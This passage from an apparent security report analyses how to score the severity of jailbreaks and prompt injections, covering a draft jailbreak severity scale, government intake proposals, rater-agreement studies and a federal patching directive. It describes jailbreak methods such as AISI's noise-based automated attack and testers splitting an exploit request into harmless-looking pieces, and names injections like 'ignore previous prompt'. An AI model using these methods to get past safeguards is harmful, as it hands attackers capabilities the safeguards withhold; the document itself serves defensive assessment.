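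The model does the same thing in each version, but the level changes "because the baseline moved". In the 2021 versions, the attacker learns of a way into a huge number of servers that no available tool would have revealed, so the jailbreak adds real capability and gets a higher level. In the present-day version, the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it, so the gain is zero and the finding is CJS-0.

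The 2021 versions also show why the scale needs room for judgement. A technique that finds only Log4Shell scores zero for breadth. If the person who discovered the technique tells only the developer, it also scores zero for discoverability. The total could then be modest even though Log4Shell was one of the worst software flaws of its decade, so a scorer would have good reason to raise the level.

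A new vulnerability is harder to score than Log4Shell, because we now know when Log4Shell became public and roughly who could have found it earlier. A scorer can run today's scanners and models on the affected program, but can't find out whether a criminal group or an intelligence agency already has the vulnerability.

### A score for case C

Anthropic classes writing an exploit as "high-risk dual use", a category for activities that security professionals do every day but attackers do too. Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to block these activities, so the jailbreak in case C got something the safeguards were meant to withhold. Its severity level still depends on facts that the case leaves open, mainly what other tools can do and how broadly the technique applies.

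| Version of case C | Capability gain | Other axes | Likely level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other available models can find and exploit the same flaw | Zero | Not rated | CJS-0 |
| No other available tool can, but the technique works only on this program and the user has told nobody | High | Low | CJS-1 or CJS-2, raised to CJS-3 |
| No other available tool can, and the technique is public, easy and works on many programs | High | High | CJS-4 |

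These levels come from Anthropic's descriptions of severity, not from a points total. The middle row's provisional level reflects Anthropic's description of jailbreaks that unlock one specific harmful behaviour as typically low to moderate in severity, because their narrowness limits the attacker. If the flaw is both new and critical, the case almost exactly matches Anthropic's first reason for raising a level. The bottom row follows Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which describes a critical jailbreak as easily discoverable, weaponizable and universal on a model that offers high uplift (another term for capability gain).

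The middle row seems to best fit case C as described, since the model is highly capable and one user found the technique. The best single score is therefore CJS-3, assuming that the flaw is critical and that the scorer has checked what other models can do. Without that check, the scorer should record a range of CJS-0 to CJS-3 and run the check next.

If the user had instead got an explanation of a common scam, the capability gain and the level would both be zero, because anyone can find that explanation with a search engine. CVSS gave these two outcomes the same score regardless of how the scorer treated control of the output.

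The scale doesn't work for case A, where the attacker steals a mailbox without learning to do anything new and the harm comes from what the assistant can reach. Resilient Cyber criticises Anthropic's four criteria for leaving out this kind of context: which systems the model can access, what it can do by itself and what data it can read. That is a fair warning against using CJS for everything. But a model can be very dangerous in case C with no access to anything, so adding a question about access wouldn't improve the score there. A jailbreak that also gives the attacker control of somebody else's agent probably needs both a CJS level for what the attacker learns to do and a CVSS score for what the agent can reach.

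### Hayum's four axes and 0DIN's framework

Hayum published his own proposal four days before Anthropic's first outline. It is meant for the US government, and it also has four axes, which he calls universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. They match Anthropic's only in part:

| Question | Anthropic | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is what comes out, given what attackers can already do? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
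| How many kinds of request does it work on? | Breadth, within cyber misuse | Universality, across all domains |
| Does it last through a long conversation or a long task? | No separate axis | Depth |
| How many people can obtain or reproduce it? | Discoverability, partly ease of weaponization | Diffusion |

The main addition is depth, which measures how long a jailbreak keeps working. A jailbreak that works for a single reply is the least serious, one that lasts a whole conversation is worse, and one that lasts through a long agent task is the worst. Depth matters for case C because a model usually has to read code and make repeated attempts to find and exploit a flaw. A jailbreak that lasts for one answer may yield only a fragment of that work. CNAS cites an example from Anthropic's model card for Fable 5, in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) developed a single-turn jailbreak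 within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic's breadth axis partly captures depth, since a broader technique is more likely to cover every step of an attack, but a technique could work on a hundred different requests and still fail on the second message of each.

Hayum's diffusion axis distinguishes publishing a technique from publishing a prompt. Anyone can paste a prompt, but people still have to work out how to apply a technique. Anthropic splits the same idea between discoverability and ease of weaponization. This is tidier, but a scorer could easily count a ready-made prompt under both.

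He gives no point values and no rule for combining the axes, so two officials could agree on all four and still disagree about the overall severity. The more useful half of the paper is a process for government. CAISI, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the National Security Agency would meet developers every month to judge whether attackers or defenders were ahead. They would also run a permanent intake for new jailbreaks, with these steps:

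1. Receive the report.
2. Reproduce the attack and variants of it.
3. Test it against models from across the industry.
4. Assess the severity on the four axes.
5. Share the result within the government.
6. Authorise public disclosure in a way that limits the security risk.

The response would then match the assessment. The mildest response is for the developer to patch the jailbreak. Stronger measures include correcting the safeguards more widely, restricting access to users with verified identities and taking the model offline. The government could also help likely targets strengthen their defences, which makes sense for case C, where the people in danger aren't the model's customers.

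Step 3 would have helped most in June, when the comparison with weaker models came from Anthropic, the company with the most to gain from the result.

The Jailbreak Evaluation Framework from 0DIN, a bug bounty programme, scores a jailbreak technique on how many vendors and models it works against, how many subjects an attacker can use it for, and how good the output is. These are sensible criteria for a bounty programme, and the output-quality factor accounts for answers that look compliant but contain nothing usable. But the framework doesn't measure whether the attacker could have got the same output elsewhere. A technique that extracted stale information from every model on the market would score well under this framework but would be rated CJS-0.

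Newer attack methods make discoverability harder to rate on any of these scales. Hayum describes Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which AISI developed in February 2026. Automated attacks had struggled with closed models because a refusal doesn't show how close the attempt came to succeeding. AISI's method adds random distortion to a batch of requests until some get through, uses the share that get through as a score, and improves the attack while gradually removing the distortion. In April, AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours of starting to test it. If a skilled team can find a new jailbreak within hours, keeping an existing one secret protects people less than a discoverability rating of zero implies.

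### The moving baseline

One objection to scoring by capability gain is that a jailbreak's score can fall from high to nothing as other models improve, even if nobody fixes the jailbreak. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats this as a general difficulty in setting thresholds for dangerous cyber capabilities, because what counts as advanced today may be routine defensive practice later.

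The falling score is correct for deciding what to do about one jailbreak. Blocking Fable 5 from finding a flaw that every scanner finds would hinder defenders and barely slow attackers. Anthropic applies the same reasoning to its classifiers. It wants them to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't, but considers it beneficial for Fable 5 to find and fix flaws that many models can find. CVSS scores also change over time when someone fills in the threat metrics. A CJS level just needs a date and a list of the tools the scorer compared, so that readers can later tell whether it still holds.

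But a falling score can mislead people who treat it as a measure of danger. If ten companies release models that can write exploits, the world probably becomes more dangerous, even though each jailbreak adds less capability than before.

Suppose also that two rival models can each write a certain kind of exploit, but only when jailbroken. Each developer can count the other's jailbroken model as an existing tool and record zero gain. Both jailbreaks then score CJS-0, although fixing both would take the capability away from attackers. Anthropic's definition of the baseline mentions scanners, public exploit frameworks and "comparable publicly deployed resources", which leaves unclear whether a jailbroken rival counts. A better rule would compare against what other hosted models do with their safeguards working. For models that anyone can download, the baseline should include everything they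 can do without safeguards, because attackers can strip the safeguards out and nobody can recall the copies.

### Whether to add the axes

Adding the ratings lets a jailbreak make up for low harm by being easy. To see how, suppose that all four axes run from 0 to 4, as capability gain does, and compare two invented findings:

| | Public prompt that helps beginners a little | Secret technique that yields expert exploits |
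|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 1 | 4 |
| Breadth | 3 | 3 |
| Ease of weaponization | 4 | 1 |
| Discoverability | 4 | 0 |
| **Total** | **12** | **8** |

The public prompt scores much higher than the secret technique. The zero rule doesn't change this, because the public prompt's capability gain is 1. A scorer can raise the secret technique's score but can't lower the public prompt's.

Anthropic has an answer to this, because it calls the scale "logarithmic in spirit". If each extra point on an axis stands for a fixed multiple, say three times the harm per attack or three times as many attackers, then adding points is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities, as a risk estimate would. The public prompt might then deserve its higher total, because giving a million people a little help can do more damage than giving one team a lot.

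The answer works only if a point represents the same multiple on every axis, and Anthropic hasn't shown that it does. Anthropic based the ratings on its own experience and feedback from partners and government. The answer also assumes that small harms add up to large ones, which isn't always true. A million beginners with slightly better phishing emails can steal a lot of money, but they probably can't shut down a power grid, whereas one expert team might. A cap would deal with the worst cases. For example, a jailbreak with a capability gain of 1 could never rate above medium, however many people could use it.

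### Misuse outside cybersecurity

CJS covers only cyber misuse. The classifiers that Anthropic built alongside it don't cover fraud without a cyber element or getting the model to reveal its system prompt, which Anthropic already publishes. A jailbreak that helps somebody make a biological weapon has no CJS level, though many people would worry about it more than about case C.

The four axes could carry over to biology fairly easily, since jailbreaks there also differ in how much they add to what an attacker can already get and in how public the technique is. The detailed ratings would have to change. CJS gives its top rating for capability gain to jailbreaks that match or accelerate experts, and rates help for beginners lower. For chemical and biological weapons, the *System Card* describes two thresholds. The lower one covers a model that could meaningfully help somebody with basic technical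 training make a known weapon, and the higher one covers a model that could replace rare expert talent. Anthropic places Fable 5.1 between the two and deploys biological safeguards on it. Help for beginners is therefore already serious in biology, and a scorer who reused the cyber ratings unchanged would underrate it.

Comparison with existing tools is also much harder in biology. In case C, a tester can give the same program to five other models and see within hours which ones produce working code, but nobody can safely check whether instructions for a pathogen would work.

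### Who does the scoring

Resilient Cyber raises the most practical objection, which is that the companies drafting the scale also sell the models it grades. Software vendors face the same objection when they score flaws in their own products. But for a model developer, the difference between CJS-0 and CJS-3 might decide whether a flagship product stays on sale, as Anthropic learned in June.

A developer has discretion even before scoring starts, because it decides what its safeguards should block. Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, lets any user look for vulnerabilities in source code, though its classifiers still block the same work on compiled programs. If Amazon's researchers gave Fable 5 source code, most of what they reported in June may now be permitted. Anthropic has reasonable grounds for the change, since people with the source code are more often defenders. But it also means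 a finding can stop being a jailbreak because the developer changed its policy.

The tests of Fable 5.1 show how much can depend on the developer's reading of a result. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm under contract to Anthropic, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get exploits for publicly known vulnerabilities. It found no universal jailbreak and got no working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. It reported 11 candidate breaks, which Anthropic then reviewed:

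- In one, the model had found and patched a vulnerability, which the policy allows.
- In the other ten, the testers had split the attack into requests that each looked defensive or educational, and Fable 5.1 never saw the target or the overall goal.
- Six of those ten produced no working exploit.
- The remaining four did, with a less capable model supplying the critical steps.

Anthropic writes that it expects less capable models "to produce comparable results when unaided". If so, the capability gain in those four sessions was zero. But this is a prediction, and the scale requires a scorer to measure the gain. A simple test is to give the weaker model the same four tasks without any material from Fable 5.1. If it fails, Fable 5.1 contributed something, and the findings deserve a level above CJS-0. Anthropic assigns no CJS level to any of the 11.

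It does state that it has found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Opus 5. Given how it describes "critical", this is compatible with quite serious findings, including the secret technique in the table above. Outsiders would learn more if the statement included the number of findings at each lower level. The published text of the draft scale hadn't changed by late November 2026.

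A developer that grades its own model often has the best evidence, because it can run the model without its safeguards and see how people use it. The rule against lowering a level stops the company from quietly marking down an awkward result, although the company still chooses the four ratings that set the level. According to Anthropic, outside researchers from CAISI tested both the original and the new safeguards on Fable 5 and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. But that judgement was about the safeguards in general, and Anthropic doesn't report a CAISI severity rating for Amazon's finding.

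Resilient Cyber proposes moving the scale to an independent body, with OWASP's AIVSS project as the most natural choice. Its author, a founding member of that project, admits the bias. He fears that every lab and regulator will otherwise invent its own scale, leaving security teams to translate between them. AIVSS would have to change considerably to take on the scale. It starts from a CVSS score, which is 0 for case C, and its ten factors describe the agent; none covers what the output enables people to do elsewhere.

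Hayum's process would deal with the conflict of interest more directly, because CAISI and the NSA would compare the jailbroken model with others themselves. Governments have interests too, and the US government acted on the Fable 5 report before anyone had published such a comparison. But if an outside body runs the same task on the jailbroken model and several others, and publishes the prompts, the number of attempts allowed and the results, a developer and an official who disagree about the severity level can at least argue from the same evidence.

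## Testing whether the scores are consistent and tell attacks apart

A severity scoring system has to pass two tests. Different people with the same evidence should give an attack about the same score, and attacks that differ in severity should get different scores. The second test is needed because a scale that rated every attack "high" would produce perfect agreement but wouldn't help a team decide what to fix first.

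### An early test on 56 attacks

In December 2024, Mansour Bahar and Wazan published an early direct test of the second point. They chose eight published attacks of each of seven types:

- white-box jailbreaks, where the attacker can inspect the model's internals
- black-box jailbreaks, where the attacker can only send prompts
- prompt injections
- evasion attacks, which make a model misread its input
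- model extraction, which copies a model or its training data
- model inference, which reveals whether particular data was in the training set
- poisoning and backdoors.

Three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI) scored every attack under DREAD, CVSS 3.1, the OWASP Risk Rating and SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization). SSVC is a decision tree that produces a priority instead of a number. The researchers reviewed the models' reasoning, challenged answers they thought were wrong, and averaged the three sets of answers.

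They concluded that scores from the existing systems vary too little to tell these attacks apart. For each type of attack, they measured how much the answers to each question varied. For DREAD and OWASP they used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For CVSS and SSVC, whose answers are words, they used entropy, which is 0 bits when all eight attacks get the same answer and 1 bit when the answers split evenly between two options.

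The answers to many questions varied very little. DREAD's damage rating had a coefficient of variation below 10% in five of the seven attack types, and discoverability was nearly always 5 or 6 out of 10. In CVSS, the attack vector was "network" for 55 of the 56 attacks. SSVC gave its most urgent priority, "Immediate", to 47 of the 56.

Here are the published results for the eight prompt injections:

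| System | Range of scores | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| DREAD | 6.2 to 8.0 | 2 medium, 6 high |
| CVSS 3.1 | 5.9 to 9.3 | 5 medium, 2 high, 1 critical |
| OWASP (likelihood × impact, divided by 10) | 1.9 to 4.4 | 2 medium, 4 high, 2 critical |
| SSVC | No number | 7 Immediate, 1 Defer |

The SSVC result fits the claim of little variation, since a team with eight findings would learn only that one of them could wait. The CVSS result doesn't fit nearly as well, because scores from 5.9 to 9.3 cover three severity bands. Four of the eight CVSS questions got the same answer for every injection. But user interaction split four to four (1 bit of entropy), and attack complexity and Scope each split five to three (0.95 bits), which together is enough to change a score substantially.

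Mansour Bahar and Wazan also suggest that OWASP's ratings out of 10 allow more variety than the few fixed answers in CVSS. But a wider scale doesn't guarantee more varied scores. DREAD also rates each factor out of 10, yet its injection scores span 1.8 points, compared with 3.4 for the CVSS scores.

### Why the scores might look flat

The eight injections might be about equally severe, so their similar scores aren't necessarily a fault. A better test uses pairs of attacks that everyone agrees differ in severity, such as the theft of the mailbox in case A and the theft of a canteen menu. CVSS 3.1 passes on this pair, with 7.1 for the mailbox and 5.4 for the menu, if the menu counts as a low confidentiality loss and the other answers stay the same. It fails on the two jailbreaks in case C, where exploit code and an explanation of a common scam get the same score.

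The study's design probably also made the scores more alike. The models scored techniques from research papers, with no particular deployed system as the target. One SSVC criterion is whether anyone has shown that an attack works, and a published attack nearly always comes with a demonstration, so almost every attack got "proof of concept". The design affects the harm questions more, because scoring a technique alone misses the difference between the read-only email assistant (5.3) and the one that sends mail (7.1).

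Rating attacks for a single sector gives scorers at least some context. In *Securing Educational LLMs*, Zahid, Sewwandi and colleagues (2025) used DREAD to rate fifty attacks on language models in education. They named four as critical: token smuggling (disguising forbidden words so that a filter misses them), adversarial prompts, direct injection and multi-step jailbreaks. Schools and universities hold a lot of personal data and often have weak security, so a rating made for them may not suit a bank.

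Zahid and colleagues chose DREAD partly because they consider its five criteria independent of one another and easy to apply. The ratings from Mansour Bahar and Wazan cast some doubt on both claims. Across their eight injections, reproducibility and exploitability correlate at about 0.7, so they may partly measure the same thing. GPT-4o also misunderstood discoverability at first, giving one jailbreak 8 out of 10 because researchers knew about it, then changing the rating to 5 when the reviewers explained the term. The education study's ranking does separate some attacks from others, but a second group of scorers would be needed to test whether they would pick the same four.

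### Disagreement behind the averages

Mansour Bahar and Wazan set out to compare attacks, but their appendix lists each model's answers, so readers can also compare the raters.

The three models' ratings differed most on what a jailbreak harms. For all eight black-box jailbreaks, Llama gave a high confidentiality loss and a low integrity loss. Perplexity found no confidentiality loss but a high integrity loss for all eight, including one that the researchers list as a privacy attack. GPT-4o gave a high confidentiality loss for seven and none for the other. The published confidentiality grade was "low" for all eight, a grade none of the models had given. The same was true of all eight white-box jailbreaks.

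Perplexity's ratings also changed with the scoring method. For the same black-box jailbreaks, it rated confidentiality loss 8 or 9 out of 10 and integrity loss 2 under the OWASP method, the reverse of its CVSS answers. This looks like the earlier dispute about whether control of the output is a harm in itself. A rater can describe a jailbreak as extracting forbidden information or as corrupting the model's behaviour.

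The raters also disagreed about injections. On average, the highest and lowest CVSS scores for the same injection were 2.4 points apart. The widest gap was for an attack called universal prompt injection, which GPT-4o scored 6.1, Perplexity 7.5 and Llama 10.0. Changing the rater could therefore change that attack's score by 3.9 points, which is more than the 3.4 points between the highest and lowest published scores for the eight injections.

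The published score for universal prompt injection was 9.3 (critical), although two of the three raters had scored it below 8. This happened because the researchers averaged the answers to each question separately and then calculated a score from the resulting vector. That vector matches Llama's except that confidentiality is "low", as in GPT-4o's rating, instead of "high", so the average stayed close to the most severe of the three ratings.

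Averaging also led to different scores for two attacks that the models had rated identically. Each of the three models gave the same vector to the "ignore previous prompt" injection and the "formalised prompt injection". But the researchers recorded the average confidentiality loss as "none" for the first and "low" for the second, so the published scores are 7.5 and 8.2.

For indirect injection, the three models each chose a different confidentiality grade, covering all three options: none, low and high. Each grade could be right for some product, and the models couldn't determine which one applied because nobody had told them which system they were scoring.

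The human review removed some plain mistakes. For instance, Llama answered that black-box jailbreaks require user interaction because the attacker has to type, and corrected this when the reviewers explained that the question concerns people other than the attacker. But the review also influenced the results the study was meant to measure. When GPT-4o gave two white-box jailbreaks identical OWASP ratings, the reviewers asked for distinct ones and it changed several numbers, so some of the variation between those two attacks resulted from their request.

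### Scores that don't match their vectors

Four of the published jailbreak scores don't follow from the vectors printed beside them. Recalculating with the version 3.1 formula gives these results:

| Attack | Published score | Score from the printed vector | What would produce the published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box jailbreak 4 | 7.1 | 7.5 | Low privileges required instead of none |
| Black-box jailbreaks 4 and 5 | 7.2 | 5.8 | A low integrity loss instead of none |
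| Black-box jailbreak 6 | 5.4 | 3.7 | Changed Scope and a low integrity loss |

The appendix explains the first, since it lists the privileges as "low" and the score matches that. For black-box jailbreaks 4 and 5, the mistake is probably in the vector. The three raters answered "none", "low" and "high" for integrity, which should average to "low" and gives the published 7.2. For the sixth, the appendix lists a low integrity loss, which raises the score from 3.7 to 4.8, but two of the three raters left Scope unchanged, so 5.4 still looks wrong.

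Some of the other figures also contain errors. The published OWASP scores for the last two injections are 2.6 and 1.9, but the listed ratings give 3.2 and 2.4. The published coefficient of variation for the reproducibility of injections is 21.1%, the highest for any DREAD factor, but the eight ratings give 14.8%.

Some of these errors are as large as the differences the study measures, so they matter to its argument, though they don't overturn the study. They also don't all skew the results the same way, since correcting the OWASP scores narrows the range for injections, while correcting black-box jailbreak 6 widens the CVSS range for jailbreaks. The individual ratings in the appendix are a safer starting point for anyone who reuses these numbers.

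### How far human scorers disagree

The raters in that study were language models from 2024, so their disagreements might be weak evidence about people. But people who score ordinary software flaws for a living also disagree a lot. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 196 CVSS users with an average of 6.5 years' experience using the system. Each scored four flaws using version 3.1.

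One flaw was in the Chrome browser, and the victim triggered it by loading hostile content. About 70% of the participants who scored it chose "network" as the attack vector, the answer in FIRST's guidance, and 30% chose "local". For a similar flaw in Adobe Acrobat, triggered by opening a malformed document, about 60% chose the official answer, "local", and 40% chose "network". The researchers measured agreement with Finn's coefficient, which is 1 when everybody gives the same answer and 0 when the answers are as scattered as random ones. It was 0.33 for Chrome and 0.21 for Acrobat, and they class both as poor.

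Scorers face the same question when an injection is hidden in a file. The attacker sends the text over the internet, but it does nothing until a program on the victim's machine reads it. Microsoft answered "local" for the GitHub Copilot attack described earlier. The evidence above suggests that a good share of experienced scorers would have answered "network", which adds a full point to the score.

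Wunder and colleagues also found inconsistent answers for user interaction and Scope. One of their test flaws was stored cross-site scripting, where the attacker plants code on a web page and it runs whenever somebody visits. Some scorers answer "none" for user interaction because the attacker doesn't have to persuade anyone to do anything. FIRST answers "required" in its published examples because the victim has to visit the page. That reasoning supports "required" for case A, where the worker has to ask for a summary, and counts against the "none" that Microsoft and NVD both chose for EchoLeak.

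Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored the same flaws again, and 68% of them gave different severity ratings than before. So if one person's score for an injection changes over several months, the product's security may not have changed.

Using more experienced scorers may not make scores more consistent. Wunder and colleagues found that correct answers depended more on the CVSS question than on the scorer's experience or knowledge of the documentation, although 30% of participants had never read the documentation. About 85% of participants considered CVSS inconsistent, but 80% still found it useful.

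These figures probably exaggerate how much scorers disagree about CVSS as a whole, because the researchers picked questions that experts had described as troublesome. But the study left out confidentiality, integrity and availability, which depend heavily on the system around the flaw. Participants complained 67 times that they lacked the context to grade those harms, compared with 20 times for the three questions under study. Attacks on language models depend even more on context, so human scorers could easily disagree more about them.

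The survey also included two weaknesses that make an attack easier without doing damage themselves, such as a web server that reveals its version number. Participants scored these inconsistently too, and some questioned whether CVSS should cover them. Before scoring the rude chatbot in case B, security teams are likely to have the same argument about whether there is anything to score.

### Agreement on AI vulnerabilities

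Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test of AIVSS in *Beyond the Mandate*. They rated 48 threats to the Agent Payments Protocol, a Google standard that lets AI agents make purchases for people, and rated each threat separately for every deployment architecture it applies to. They then used eight independent raters to test whether other experts would assign the same severity bands.

A scorer who rates a threat for one architecture knows which system is at risk, unlike the raters of the 56 attacks. But matching bands is easier than matching vectors, because two scorers can disagree about several of the ten AIVSS factors and still choose the same band. Some agreement also happens by chance. Only eight of the 48 threats reached the high band under any architecture, so two people who labelled threats "high" or "not high" at random in those proportions would agree 72% of the time.

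Researchers have also compared language models with human scorers. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) describes a scanner that looks for indirect injection vulnerabilities in tools that agents can call. On 125 tools, its agreement with human risk judgements, averaged over four questions, was 83.8% with GPT-5.4, 82.2% with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 74.8% with Qwen3.8-27B. The models did much better at finding vulnerable tools. Of 95 that the researchers had confirmed could deliver an attacker's instructions, GPT-5.4 missed one and the other two missed none. These low miss counts are less impressive given that the models flagged between 143 and 164 of the 177 tools they examined. Still, a model that finds injection vulnerabilities well may not grade them equally well.

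The grades for harm may be the weakest part of the scores. *Can LLMs Classify CVEs?* (2025) compared language models with a simpler method, which turns each vulnerability description into numbers and trains a classifier on existing scores. The simpler method did better on confidentiality, integrity and availability, where the three models had also disagreed when scoring jailbreaks. Mansour Bahar and Wazan had checked their raters on nine older software flaws, and the models reproduced the official CVSS vector for seven. But those vectors were already public, so they may have been in the models' training data.

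A high correlation between two models' scores can also be misleading. *VSF-Med* (2025), a scoring framework for medical models that read both images and text, used GPT-4o-mini and Claude as judges on eight measures, including how well a prompt injection worked. The judges' scores had an average correlation above 0.82 on all eight. Correlation shows whether two judges rank cases similarly, but it doesn't reflect a constant difference between their scores. If one judge always scored cases exactly one point higher than the other, the correlation would be perfect even though the judges never agreed on a score.

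### A check with two scorers

A security team can test its own scoring without a large study, by having two people score the same finding separately.

1. Give both people the same written record, including what the user asked for, what the model can read and do, and what happened in the test.
2. Have each person choose a vector alone and write a short reason for each answer, along with anything they had to assume.
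3. Compare the vectors one answer at a time, before anyone looks at the scores.
4. Sort each difference by cause. If a fact is missing, test for it. If the two people read a rule differently, agree on a reading and write it down for next time. If one person made a mistake, correct it.
5. If a difference remains, record both vectors and the assumption that separates them. Don't average them.

The third step matters because two people can reach the same score for different reasons. Suppose one scorer in case A records a high confidentiality loss and a low integrity loss because the attacker took the mailbox. The other records a low confidentiality loss and a high integrity loss because they think the attacker got only a few unimportant messages but could have sent convincing orders in the worker's name. With the other answers unchanged, both get 7.1 in version 3.1. A manager who compared only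 the scores would think the scorers agreed, although one would probably want to stop data leaving and the other to stop forged messages.

After twenty or so findings, the team can work out which questions cause trouble. The share of matching answers is a start, but it flatters questions that nearly always get the same answer. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

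Suppose two scorers give the same answer on user interaction for 16 of 20 findings, or 80%, and each of them answers "required" 80% of the time. By chance alone they would agree 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, which is much weaker agreement than the 80% suggests. If both scorers answer "network" for every finding, kappa can't be calculated, because chance agreement is 100% and the denominator is zero.

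The team should also include a few findings it has already scored, with the old answers hidden, to see whether its scorers are as inconsistent as those Wunder and colleagues followed. A pair of findings that clearly differ in severity, such as the mailbox and the canteen menu, tests whether the scores tell attacks apart. If both get the same score, the scorers may have rated the words "prompt injection" rather than the damage.

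## Turning a score into a decision

Two scorers can agree that case A is a 7.1 and still need to decide whether to call an engineer tonight, because a severity score doesn't cover whether anyone is using the attack, how much work a fix would take or what other work is waiting. A team that fixes the highest scores first might start with a 9.3 like EchoLeak, which Microsoft had already fixed on its own servers when it published the score, before turning to a 7.1 that attackers are using.

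### SSVC's questions for a supplier

SSVC has separate decision trees for suppliers, who write fixes, and deployers, who install them. A supplier who follows CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Creation* answers four questions. These are reasonable answers for case A, assuming that a researcher reported the attack privately:

| Question | Possible answers | Case A |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation: is there evidence that attackers use the flaw? | None, public proof of concept, active | None |
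| Utility: how much does an attacker gain for the effort? | Laborious, efficient, super effective | Efficient |
| Technical impact: how much control or information does an attacker get? | Partial, total | Total |
| Public safety impact: could members of the public come to harm? | Minimal, significant | Minimal |

Utility needs the most thought. According to *Compound Decision Points*, a draft page of the SSVC documentation, it depends on whether an attacker can automate the attack and whether each target holds a lot of value or a little. An attack with neither advantage is rated laborious, one with a single advantage is efficient, and one with both is super effective. Case A is efficient because a program can send the same email to thousands of workers and each mailbox holds only one worker's mail. SecPod, a security vendor, lists reasons to treat an attack as not automatable, such as needing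 a person to direct it at each target. If the attacker had to rewrite the email for every worker, the utility would drop to laborious.

The supplier then chooses one of four priorities: defer, scheduled (fix it in a regular update), out-of-cycle (fix it sooner) or immediate. CERT/CC defines "immediate" as releasing a fix as quickly as possible with all available resources. Teams using the tree can choose different priorities for the same case, as long as each team documents its choice and applies it consistently. CERT/CC gives an example that matches case A, with total technical impact, efficient utility and little or no effect on public safety. It accepts that one team might choose scheduled and another out-of-cycle. Out-of-cycle seems better for case A, because workers can protect themselves only by giving up the assistant.

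CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* points out that the answer to the exploitation question can change at any time. If somebody posts a working version of the email, the supplier should go through the decision tree again.

Like CVSS, SSVC has no input for attack success rate. A new model version that cut the rate in case A from 60% to 2% would change none of the four answers, unless the team decided that such an unreliable attack no longer counted as automatable. The attack probably should still count, since an attacker who emailed 10,000 workers would compromise about 200 mailboxes.

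### Known exploitation and EPSS

Two public sources help with the exploitation question for ordinary software. CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue (KEV), first published in November 2021, lists flaws that attackers have used. It grew out of the agency's own use of SSVC, according to CISA (2022). The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), run by FIRST, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given vulnerability in the next 30 days. With both sources, a team can prioritise a medium-severity flaw that is under attack over a critical one that nobody is exploiting.

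Both sources identify flaws by their CVE numbers, so they omit most jailbreaks and any injection that a vendor fixed without publishing a record. A team that finds no KEV entry for the attack in case C still can't tell whether people are using it. Even an injection with a CVE record may get a misleadingly low forecast, because EPSS is trained on recorded exploitation attempts, and an email in plain English is less likely to set off a detector than a malformed network packet. The team's own logs are probably a better source. If the assistant has been sending mail to addresses that the worker had never written to, somebody may already be using the attack.

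### What BOD 26-04 changed

On June 10, 2026, CISA ordered US federal civilian agencies to stop treating all flaws alike. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) sets the urgency of a repair by four yes-or-no questions:

- Is the vulnerable system publicly exposed?
- Is the flaw's CVE number in the KEV catalogue?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the exploit?
- Does the attacker gain total control, or only partial control?

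The directive replaced two older ones, and agencies no longer have to use CVSS to set priorities, as Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*, reports. The four questions have 16 possible combinations of answers. The security vendor Tenable groups them by deadline in Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026):

| Answers | Deadline |
|---|---|
| In KEV, total control | Three days, with a check for intruders |
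| Not in KEV, but exposed, automatable and total control | Three days |
| Most other KEV flaws, and several risky combinations outside KEV | 14 days |
| Lower-risk combinations, such as automatable but not exposed and only partial control | 60 days |
| "No" to exposure, KEV and automation, with only partial control | The next major upgrade |

Agencies must meet these deadlines from December 7, 2026. When CISA tried the scheme on data from one large agency, 1% of the flaws fell in the three-day group and 60% could wait for an upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. That spread is much more useful than the one in the worked AIVSS examples, where nothing rated below high. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV section at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies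 can meet them.

CISA says it publishes the answers on KEV, automation and control for every CVE number. Garrity reports in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines* that only 45.8% of CVE records have them, although Garrity's company, VulnCheck, sells the missing answers.

EchoLeak is a good test of how the directive handles an injection. CISA had judged that attackers could automate it and that its impact was total. Since there were no known attacks, agencies would have three days to fix it on an exposed system and longer on one that isn't exposed. But Tenable describes an exposed system as one that can be reached from outside through a routable network address, and the EchoLeak attacker only sent an email and never connected to the victim's systems. An agency that applied this definition literally could classify an assistant that reads email from strangers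 as not exposed. For language models, it would be better to ask whether an outsider can get text into the model's input.

An agency also couldn't have patched EchoLeak, because only Microsoft could change Copilot. The US law firm Wiley Rein notes in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) that the guidance doesn't cover flaws that have no patch. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, has a more practical rule under which a provider doesn't have to fully fix a flaw once it has made the flaw no longer automatable or no longer reachable from the internet. Prompt injection usually needs the same kind of partial fix, because nobody knows how to remove the underlying weakness.

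### Can a set of guardrails ever be complete?

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, argues that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt. The argument adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a fixed set of mathematical rules can't prove every true statement. The paper, *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, appeared as a preprint (Vassilev, 2025), and *IEEE Security & Privacy* published it in May 2026.

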